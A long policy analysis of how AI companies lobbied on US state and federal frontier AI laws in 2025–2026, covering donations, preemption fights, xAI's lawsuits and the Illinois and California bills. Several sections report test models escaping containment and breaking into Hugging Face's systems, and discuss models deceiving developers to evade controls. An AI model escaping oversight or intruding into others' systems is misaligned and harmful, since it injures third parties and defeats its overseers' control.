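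Some OpenAI employees did not accept the distinction between the company and its president. Employees pressed Lehane about Leading the Future at a tense meeting in May, and some gave money to a rival group, according to an article that the Center for Political Accountability (2026) reposted. On 30 September the *New York Times* reported that Brockman would not give the second half of the $50 million he and his wife had promised (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). He told staff that the matter had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributed his decision to pressure from employees. By the time of the *Times* report, the primary had been over for three months and Leading the Future had received the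 first $25 million.

Brockman's gift is therefore poor evidence of OpenAI's position on the RAISE Act, which the company stated in its own name, but it is better evidence of what OpenAI's leadership was willing to tolerate. For most of a year, the company could praise the law while its president's money helped punish the man who wrote it, and it publicly distanced itself only after its employees complained.

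### Anthropic's gift

Anthropic gave to Public First Action as a company. In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "vast resources" had gone to organisations opposing AI safeguards and that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". It also listed the policies it hoped the group would promote. Its gift is therefore much better evidence of a company position than Brockman's.

But Anthropic's gift did not pay for Bores's campaign advertising. In February, Reuters and many other outlets reported that Anthropic was paying to back political candidates. In April, however, an Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that the company had barred the money from being used to influence federal elections (*Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*). In July, Anthropic (2026) said neither of its gifts could be used to influence the election of any federal, state or local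 candidate.

Anthropic did not mention the restriction in February and did not correct the mistaken reports for two months. It disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law barring government contractors from making political contributions, so the restriction may have been a legal precaution. As Transformer pointed out, Public First Action probably benefited in the meantime from appearing to have a rich company behind its election spending.

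The restriction also leaves room for election spending. Tax rules stop this kind of nonprofit from making election work its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that such work must stay below half of its spending. A large gift for public education raises the total, so the group can spend more of other donors' money on elections. Some of the permitted work also closely resembles campaigning. One Public First Action advertisement said that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked people to call him and urge him to support AI safeguards, but did not tell them how to vote.

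Anthropic's leaders also gave their own money. Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). He and five other employees gave the Public First super PAC more than $2.2 million, InternetUA reported. If Brockman's $25 million counts as OpenAI's, this money counts as Anthropic's. The distinction between personal and company money matters less for Anthropic, because Amodei's gift is consistent with the company's stated policy.

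None of this means that Anthropic supported the bill Bores first passed in June 2025, which Jack Clark had criticised, but the company's views did move closer to it. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that transparency alone was "insufficient" and that governments should ultimately be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. The ban in the 2025 bill had a similar aim.

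### What it cost Bores to sponsor the bill

There is little evidence that Bores lost his race because he took on the AI industry. Lasher was the favourite and the chosen successor of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind him. Lasher had also backed the RAISE Act, so voters who opposed AI regulation had no reason to choose him over Bores.

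Nathan Calvin of Encode argued instead that the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash carried him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Bores said the spending had "served to elevate the issue of AI". Calvin's group had campaigned for laws like the RAISE Act, so his account is sympathetic to Bores, and candidates in crowded races often poll low until more voters have heard of them. Still, some of the $19 million for Bores was clearly a response to the attacks, as Larsen's was, and Bores might have received far less without them.

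Leading the Future did not celebrate. Its election-night statement did not name Bores and spoke of "strong and smart guardrails". The group may have been unsure that it had won anything, and it may also have wanted to avoid offending Lasher.

Other results were more encouraging for sponsors of AI bills. On the same day in Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill, won a state Senate primary. CNBC reported that Bores was the only one of the 11 candidates backed by Public First Action who had lost. That record is less impressive than it looks, because the AI groups mostly support incumbents, who usually win. AI was also not a deciding issue for most voters. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that it ranked 29th of 39 issues.

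The race does show that sponsoring a bill like the RAISE Act can draw about $8 million of hostile spending in a primary. Bores could withstand this because other donors spent more than twice as much to help him. Kovacevich found it "hard to see another battle like this particular one on the horizon", so the next sponsor may not get the same help. The next sponsor may not face the same attack, either. Bot Mutiny reported that by 26 October Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races, while its network still held $34 million in cash.

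## What the companies asked of Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all said in 2024 or 2025 that they preferred a federal law on frontier AI to a collection of state laws. Such a law could set a minimum that states may add to, replace state laws with federal duties, or forbid state laws and put nothing in their place. A company covered by SB 53 would probably have more duties under a federal minimum, similar duties under a replacement, and hardly any under a ban alone. Only the documents show which of these a company wanted, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's requests both changed between 2025 and 2026.

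### OpenAI's offer of March 2025

On 13 March 2025, OpenAI's Chris Lehane answered a White House request for ideas on a national AI plan. OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies partner with the Commerce Department on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" and let federal agencies learn about and test their models. In return, the companies would get classified information about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and "preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Its example of such regulation was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier.

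Lehane put it more bluntly in an interview quoted in Tech.co's *OpenAI Asks Trump for Relief From State AI Regulations*. He said part of the incentive for working with federal testers "ought to be that you don't have to go through the state stuff".

This proposal comes closest to a ban on state rules with nothing to replace them. Federal officials would have learned a good deal from the tests, but participation would have been optional, and companies that took part would have exchanged binding state duties for voluntary ones. The submission justified this exchange by citing 781 AI-related state bills that year. Like the total Meta cited later, that count is weak evidence about frontier rules, and no state had a frontier safety law at the time.

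OpenAI conceded in a footnote that overriding state laws "will require an act of Congress", though President Trump later tried to do much the same thing by executive order. The need for an act of Congress helps explain why OpenAI turned to Newsom that August, after Congress had refused to act.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban came with no federal safety rules. Its exemptions included state laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

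Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, cited two unnamed people who said the company was asking members of Congress to vote against the bill, and that this had angered White House staff working on AI. Dario Amodei then opposed the moratorium under his own name in the New York Times, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" and saying that without a federal plan it would be "the worst of both worlds", according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*.

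In June 2025, Amodei wanted Congress to make companies publish their testing policies and their plans for reducing risk, and he agreed that such a standard could then supersede state laws. Anthropic would therefore accept preemption in exchange for a federal transparency law about as demanding as SB 53, which California passed three months later.

Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium hurt the company, which needed the administration's goodwill. Albergotti thought it might still be a smart long-term strategy, because researchers might see Anthropic as more principled and want to work there. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Anthropic's opposition probably did not decide the outcome, since one company's lobbying does not produce a margin that wide.

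Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. In November Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). A coalition of technology companies, backed by the White House's AI chief, wanted a ban on state AI regulation added to the yearly defence bill. By 2 December the effort had apparently failed (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025).

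### The executive order of December 2025

Nine days later Trump acted without Congress by signing an order. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The order could not repeal any state law, and SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later.

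Eight days after Trump signed the order, OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed New York's RAISE Act and repeated that they wanted a federal law. This suggests that they did not consider the matter settled and were not counting on the task force to get rid of state frontier AI laws. Elon Musk's xAI made direct use of the order, as described below.

In March 2026 the administration published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement suggesting that federal law already overrides some state AI laws, such as Colorado's, where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) also described the administration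 directly pressuring Republican allies in Florida and Utah. None of this gave companies the certainty they said they wanted, because they still had to comply with state laws while the government argued that some might be invalid.

### xAI's lawsuits

Companies can also ask courts to strike down state laws, and xAI has sued twice. In December 2025 it challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. On 5 March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, criticising xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)). xAI appealed. The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had not sued and had already posted their disclosures.

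On 9 April xAI sued Colorado over a 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists claims that the law violated free speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection. In the suit, xAI cited the White House's executive orders and said a patchwork of state rules could "hamper innovation", according to Insurance Journal (2026).

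No court ruled on these claims. Colorado paused the law during the case, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement based mainly on giving people notice. xAI got much of what it wanted, but legislators were already rewriting the law while the suit was pending and might have done so without it.

xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" protected by the First Amendment, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. If courts accepted this as a reason a state cannot force a developer to publish or change things, Congress could not easily do so either, so the free speech argument goes further than preemption. The interstate commerce argument limits only states, so a company that wanted federal rules in place of state ones would not need the free speech argument.

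Neither suit concerns SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and neither of the challenged laws deals with catastrophic risk. But SB 53 also requires developers to publish information, so a win for xAI in California could encourage a challenge to SB 53.

### Anthropic names its price

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic published more specific conditions for preemption than any of the other companies has. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) says Congress should not override state law unless it enacts "a rigorous federal regime" at least as strong as "the strongest measures proposed in this framework".

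The proposed measures go well beyond disclosure. Large developers would publish a risk report every six months and hire independent evaluators, who could publish their disagreements. They would report stolen model weights within 15 days and protect employees and contractors who raise concerns. In 2024, Anthropic had wanted to exclude contractors from such protections. The framework also calls for an eventual way to block or deter the release of very dangerous models, but leaves lawmakers to choose from a range of options.

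Even a law this strong could override state law only on the subjects Congress chose to regulate, such as catastrophic-risk testing. Complying with it "should not itself confer immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under other state laws, which is nearly the opposite of what OpenAI asked of Newsom.

Anthropic was now asking for considerably more in exchange for preemption than Amodei had in his 2025 offer. Its terms may partly have been a way to oppose preemption while sounding reasonable, since they were so demanding. As with SB 53, Anthropic's competitors would also have to change more than Anthropic to comply. But a company that only wanted to get rid of state laws would be unlikely to ask for a federal agency that might block its own models.

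Anthropic had reasons for caution when it published this. It was preparing to go public and had fallen out with the administration over military uses of its models. Rozen (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* that the company would need Trump's support to get its policies through Washington.

### OpenAI's turn to mandatory rules

OpenAI had also changed its position by then. On 2 June 2026 it published a blueprint for a federal framework that would write SB 53, the RAISE Act and a pending Illinois bill into national law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Lehane's July 2026 essay, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, described the states as aligning on safeguards while Washington worked towards a national standard.

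In September OpenAI asked for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists its requests, including common protocols for independent assessment, incident reports, and tests for misaligned behaviour that a model would have to pass before release. Companies would also have to give prompt written notice when a model bypassed security controls. Seven weeks earlier OpenAI had disclosed that one of its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems.

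This is very different from the "purely voluntary" partnership of March 2025. The Next Web objected that a large laboratory already does everything on the list, so the rules would burden smaller companies more. The strength of that objection depends on whether the rules would cover small companies, which is unclear because OpenAI wanted them to apply according to what a model can do.

OpenAI also said it would keep supporting state bills until Congress acted, and it backed four in California that week. The Next Web concluded that OpenAI cares about which rules states pass but does not object to state rules as such, which fits the company's documents. But Anthropic had said what a federal law must contain before it may override a state's, while OpenAI's list reads as a set of requests. It is less clear what OpenAI would do if Congress offered preemption and granted only half of them.

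### Google, Microsoft and Meta

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the main policy documents of five developers in November 2026. The table uses its findings for Google, Microsoft and Meta, and the companies' own documents for the others.

| Company | What it asked for | What would happen to state frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Voluntary federal testing | Participating companies would escape them |
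| OpenAI, 2026 | Mandatory federal rules modelled on state laws | A national standard would eventually take over, with states leading on subjects such as child safety |
| Anthropic, June 2025 | A federal transparency standard | The standard could supersede them |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Testing, outside evaluators and a way to stop dangerous releases | They stand unless the federal law is at least this strong |
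| Google | Developers certify their own models to a new industry-funded body under government supervision | No explicit position |
| Microsoft | Federal licences for powerful models (2023) | Its president, Brad Smith, criticises the patchwork |
| Meta | Government access to partly trained models, and no review before release | Complains of a patchwork; no federal replacement named |
| xAI | Court orders against two state laws, neither on frontier safety | Not stated |

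Meta comes closest to wanting neither federal nor state regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead. He offered the government technical staff and early access to models, but Pielemeier and colleagues found no mention of outside audits. Google's position is less clear. Its proposal would create real federal duties, but Google has not said whether it also wants states not to regulate.

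### The federal bills

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined duties for frontier developers with a three-year freeze on state laws on AI model development. Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to parts of it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption of state law was so broad that it would do more harm than good.

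The sponsors narrowed the preemption and introduced a new version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire independent auditors every year. Licensed verifiers would also check the largest of these developers. The Secretary of Commerce could temporarily suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company that ignored the order could face a penalty of $10 million a day. Developers would get some protection in exchange, because no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground.

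Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the section covers laws already in force, but it also bars states from enforcing such duties, which suggests that it does. It protects every company that builds an AI model, including those too small for the heavier federal duties. Those duties would begin up to a year after the bill became law, while the preemption clause has no such delay. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

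Set against Anthropic's conditions, the July text comes fairly close but does not meet them:

| Subject | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers with the main duties | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
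| Outside checks | Independent evaluators within six months | Yearly audits within a year, plus licensed verifiers for the very largest |
| Theft of model weights | Must report | Counts as a critical safety incident |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | No way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* |
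| Stopping a dangerous model | Several options | Emergency orders |

If Anthropic applied its test literally, either the whistleblower gap or the higher computing threshold would be enough for it to oppose preemption. In practice, it might well accept a compromise, as it did with SB 53.

*What They're Saying*, a list of supporters that Lori Trahan's office published within a week of the bill's introduction, includes no frontier developer. Most of its names are from research institutes and AI safety groups. TechNet, to which several of the developers have belonged, responded to the bill by calling June's broader draft "a constructive starting point". The developers may have been negotiating privately, and a sponsor's list of praise leaves out critics. Still, several developers had been asking for a federal law for two years, and this bill was the most serious one before Congress.

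The bill had not left committee by the end of November. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and on 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that calls for "floor preemption". The bill would then set a minimum standard instead of replacing state laws, so states could keep more protective ones. Anthropic could easily accept this, since it already wants states to keep their authority unless the federal law is very strong. OpenAI would find it harder to accept, because New York or California could keep adding to the national standard it has asked for.

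## Company positions on state bills in 2026

States continued to work on AI bills while Congress debated preemption. OpenAI and Anthropic backed rival bills in Illinois in the spring, then both supported a compromise that includes the yearly audits California had dropped from SB 53. In August, a month after its models had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter.

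### Illinois

OpenAI first backed Illinois bill SB 3444, which would have limited frontier developers' liability when their models cause mass harm. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), a developer would not have been liable for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion of property damage. This protection would have applied even if the developer's model had helped somebody make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. To qualify, the developer had to have a public safety plan and could not have caused the incident "intentionally or recklessly". The bill gave the state no way to enforce the plan.

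The shield would have given companies the most protection in the worst cases. Suppose a company publishes a plan, carelessly skips one of the tests in it, and releases a model that helps a terrorist kill 200 people. Carelessness normally falls short of recklessness, so the victims' families would probably get nothing from the company. If the model had helped kill 20 people instead, the shield would not apply and the families could sue under ordinary law.

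OpenAI said the bill reduced the risk of serious harm while keeping the technology available to people and businesses. Two law professors told Munis it asked too little in return. Anat Lior of Drexel University said the law usually holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove with AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible". Weil has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, so he was unlikely to approve, but he described the exchange accurately.

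Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This exaggerates a little, since the shield did not cover reckless companies or smaller disasters. The position fits what Anthropic told California in 2024, when it wanted companies to be careful mainly because they feared liability after a catastrophe. A shield like SB 3444's would have removed most of that fear.

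Anthropic supported SB 3261 instead. The bill would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection and to report serious incidents, and it would have made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic also supported HB 4705, a House bill with similar duties on child safety. Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations*, described HB 4705 as more stringent than the bill that eventually passed.

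That bill was SB 315, sponsored by Senator Mary Edly-Allen. Both companies had hired lobbyists in the state capital and took part in the negotiations. Edly-Allen had been sponsoring a Senate version of HB 4705, but she switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" from the talks. Moore does not report whose red lines they were. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 on 13 May, the day before a committee sent it to the full Senate, and an Anthropic lobbyist told the committee that his company supported it too.

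Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July. It copies most of SB 53, including the computing and revenue thresholds, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. The state can ask for the full report. The law also protects contractors who report dangers, as SB 53 did until the legislature removed that protection.

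Crowell & Moring mention no liability shield in the signed law, so OpenAI gave up the shield and Anthropic gave up the child safety rules, at least in this bill. OpenAI probably gave up less, because experts had told Munis in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. California's law did not require it to, according to a Politico report repeated in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

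SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", and most categories of these require that somebody was hurt or that a catastrophe happened. A break-in that injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion does not qualify under those categories. The closest category that requires no injury covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The models had escaped an environment meant to contain them, but that does not necessarily mean they deceived the developer, and a company's lawyers could also dispute how much the escape had raised the risk.

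The Illinois law, signed weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, defines incidents in much the same way and probably would not have required a report either. OpenAI and Anthropic had both helped negotiate it.

An earlier draft of SB 53 required a company to tell the state the first time a model reached a danger threshold that the company had set for itself. California's legislators had also removed that requirement in 2025. Less than a month after the incident, OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The earlier draft would probably have required OpenAI to report this to the state, but under the law as passed, the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to announce it.

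### What OpenAI asked for in August

On 21 August OpenAI's global affairs team wrote on LinkedIn that SB 53 was an "important foundation for frontier AI safety" and that California should amend it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the main request, that developers monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training or evaluation. OpenAI defined such an incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

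OpenAI's proposal would have extended SB 53, which mostly makes companies describe what they do, by requiring a particular safety practice. That is closer to the prescriptive rules that Anthropic had disliked in SB 1047. The proposal also covered the period before release, when no customer has the model and outsiders have little chance of noticing a problem.

OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is narrow and closely fits its own accident. If a model evaded its developer's monitoring but never touched another company's systems, that would not count, although the cybersecurity rules might help prevent it. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, that would not count either, because no model would have misbehaved. SB 53's weak rule on stolen weights would have stayed the same.

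In September Lehane said a company should give "prompt written notice to affected parties" when its model, during development or evaluation, gets past another organisation's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. He did not say that California should be told. He supported reporting other serious incidents to the federal government, and said OpenAI was still working out which ones to include.

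OpenAI is not known to have asked California to change which companies SB 53 covers, so the new duties would presumably have applied to frontier developers as the law already defines them. Lehane was clearer about a federal law, which he wanted to bind "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems" and to leave out start-ups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier.

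OpenAI was already doing much of what it wanted the law to require. By September it was monitoring everything Astra did in testing, including its written reasoning, and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before most staff could use it. The company said this had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI therefore had an obvious interest in its competitors having to do the same. Anthropic had a similar interest in SB 53, when it wanted every large developer to publish the kind of safety reports it already wrote.

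Constantin called OpenAI the first major laboratory to ask for changes to the law. That is true of formal amendments, though Anthropic had listed three improvements it wanted when it endorsed the bill a year earlier. OpenAI asked when the legislature was about to finish its work for the year, which left little time to draft and debate a new set of duties, and the request seems to have produced no amendment. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the things California needed to do.

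### The September endorsements

On 9 September OpenAI endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature. Governor Newsom signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, within hours. Anthropic had endorsed the same two in August, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*.

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to start designating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also convene working groups on standards and report their findings to the legislature, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out the audits that state law requires, Xinhua's *California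 enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported.

Neither law requires frontier developers to be audited. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) referred to "California's new audit requirements", but the requirements apply to the auditors. The press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework". In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had noted that California still had no law requiring independent audits of AI, and SB 53 still doesn't require them. The two laws could matter more if California later follows Illinois, because qualified auditors would be available. A shortage of auditors was one of the arguments against SB 53's audits in 2025.

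SB 813 had also begun as a quite different bill. Its March 2025 version would have given a company civil immunity for harm caused by its model if a state-approved private body had certified the model, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). Another version offered weaker protection, with courts presuming that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The legislature later removed this as well. Even the original was stricter than the Illinois shield in one respect, because it required an outside body to approve the model, while SB 3444 accepted a plan the company had written itself.

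Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the four bills in the past and had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". He did not say which bills, or what the company had disliked about them. OpenAI still preferred federal assessments, and Lehane argued that only the federal government could set consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. He called California's law a way to establish the rules in the meantime.

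OpenAI risked little by endorsing the bills. The legislature had finished voting, the duties fell mainly on others, and a governor who had just heard about a string of AI incidents was likely to sign. Anthropic's earlier endorsement may have come while the vote was still open, but the laws would burden it no more than they would burden OpenAI. Gizmodo's description of the bills as industry-approved fits the two companies, but it fits the wider industry less well. Technology trade associations had opposed SB 813, and the Business Software Alliance opposed both bills because it expected a separate Californian auditing system to make regulation more fragmented.

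Another problem is how independent the assessors can be. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident. According to an article reposted by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI on a model from the same family as the ones that carried out the attack. METR probably could not have done the investigation without the credits, and accepting them does not show that its findings were wrong. But SB 813 requires verification organisations to remain independent of the companies they assess, and the agency will have to decide whether such help is compatible with that requirement.

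The other two bills were SB 1119, on protecting children who use companion chatbots, and AB 1864, which requires makers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Newsom signed AB 1864 on 30 September, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

### Reverse federalism

In July 2026 Lehane described the progress he saw in reverse federalism, OpenAI's plan for states to pass matching laws that Congress would later adopt. He said California had supplied the disclosure rules, New York had shown that another state could adopt them, and Illinois had added independent checks.

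He said such laws should require a published safety framework with risk assessment results, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He accepted that legislators often add other provisions to win votes, but warned that without discipline this would lead to "policy creep" and leave a patchwork of laws that regulators would struggle to enforce and consumers would find confusing. He thought the cost of complying would fall hardest on start-ups and small companies. He also warned against "mission creep", meaning states taking on national security risks or highly technical reviews that federal experts could handle better.

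Matching laws have practical advantages. Crowell & Moring advised clients that the three states' duties were similar enough for a company to meet them with one compliance programme. The states can also compare reports and share what they learn.

If every state copied the last one, the standard would never rise. Illinois added audits instead of copying SB 53 exactly, and by July OpenAI counted audits among the essential elements. A few months earlier, audits would have been a good example of policy creep, since neither California nor New York required them. It is hard to see how anyone could tell in advance which additions are creep and which will become part of the common standard.

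OpenAI had the same difficulty. Five weeks after warning about policy creep, it asked California for monitoring and security duties that went beyond all three items on its list. In September Lehane wrote that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place". This is a sensible correction, but it leaves little of the July warning. SB 813 also has a state agency decide who is competent to carry out technical reviews, although the reviews will be private. Lehane supported the bill in the absence of federal action.

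Anthropic also wanted a federal law, but its choices in Illinois suggest that it wanted each state to go further than the last. It backed bills with child safety duties that SB 53 lacked, and accepted the narrower SB 315 only as the result of negotiations. In June Dario Amodei had called for regulation to "go beyond transparency" and require outside testing. The Assembly committee's staff contrasted this with Anthropic's view in 2024, when it expected testing to be required eventually but thought nobody yet knew what the right test would be.

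By September, Anthropic and OpenAI differed less than they had in April. Both supported audits and had endorsed the same two California laws. They still differed over unusually strict state bills. Anthropic would probably treat such a bill as progress, while OpenAI would have to decide whether the bill had gone too far ahead of the other states.

### Whether OpenAI "supported" SB 53

In his September post Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315". The sentence treats three rather different histories as one:

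| Law | OpenAI's public position before the legislature's final vote | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No formal position; asked Newsom to accept federal or EU commitments as compliance | Welcomed the law when Newsom signed it; asked for a stricter version in August 2026 |
| RAISE Act | None known | Approved when Governor Hochul signed it |
| SB 315 | Endorsed it in May 2026, before the Senate voted | Praised it as one of the country's strongest frontier safety laws |

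Of these bills, SB 315 is the only one OpenAI clearly supported while its support could have helped the bill pass. When SB 53 was before the legislature, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed Anthropic, but not OpenAI, among the bill's supporters. Defending OpenAI that October, Jason Kwon said it "did not oppose" the bill, but he did not claim that it had supported it.

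Journalists, by contrast, have overstated OpenAI's opposition to SB 53. Engadget wrote that OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024, confusing it with SB 1047. Constantin called SB 53 a law OpenAI "once fought", and Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the company had lobbied against it. The news report *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) described the signing as the end of "a lobbying battle" with companies including OpenAI and Meta. These accounts are closer to what happened than Lehane's, although OpenAI never registered as an opponent. The fairest description is that OpenAI tried to avoid most of SB 53 in 2025, accepted it once it was law, and has supported it since.

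### Whether the rules protect incumbents

Critics have long suspected that large AI companies ask for regulation because their smaller competitors cannot afford to comply. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells systems for controlling AI, made this argument about OpenAI's August request. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that monitoring during development would need staff, technology and internal committees, and that the expense could create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had made a similar point to Newsom in 2025.

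The argument is weak against SB 53 in its current form, because few start-ups come near the $500 million revenue threshold for its heavier duties. Kimura's version depended on the rules eventually applying to more companies. That could happen without new legislation, because the computing threshold is fixed while training runs keep growing. Crowell & Moring cite a forecast of about 30 models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will come from the same few developers, and the revenue threshold would still exempt smaller developers from the heavier duties.

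The test will not protect a company that has recently passed $500 million and is trying to catch up with OpenAI. Monitoring takes staff and computing power, and such a company would have less of both to spare. If California adopted OpenAI's proposal, the competitors most likely to suffer would be companies of this size and large ones that had spent little on monitoring. This would harm competition, but the harm would come from making companies pay for the risks they create, and a developer whose models might break into other people's systems ought to pay to monitor those models.

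Lehane responded to the objection in September, arguing that public rules would reduce the concentration of power because the leading laboratories now mostly write their own rules. He added that safety policy should not become a way to restrict open models, which compete mainly on cost and control. His first point is fair but does not really answer Kimura, because a law can take power away from OpenAI and still leave it better placed than a smaller rival.

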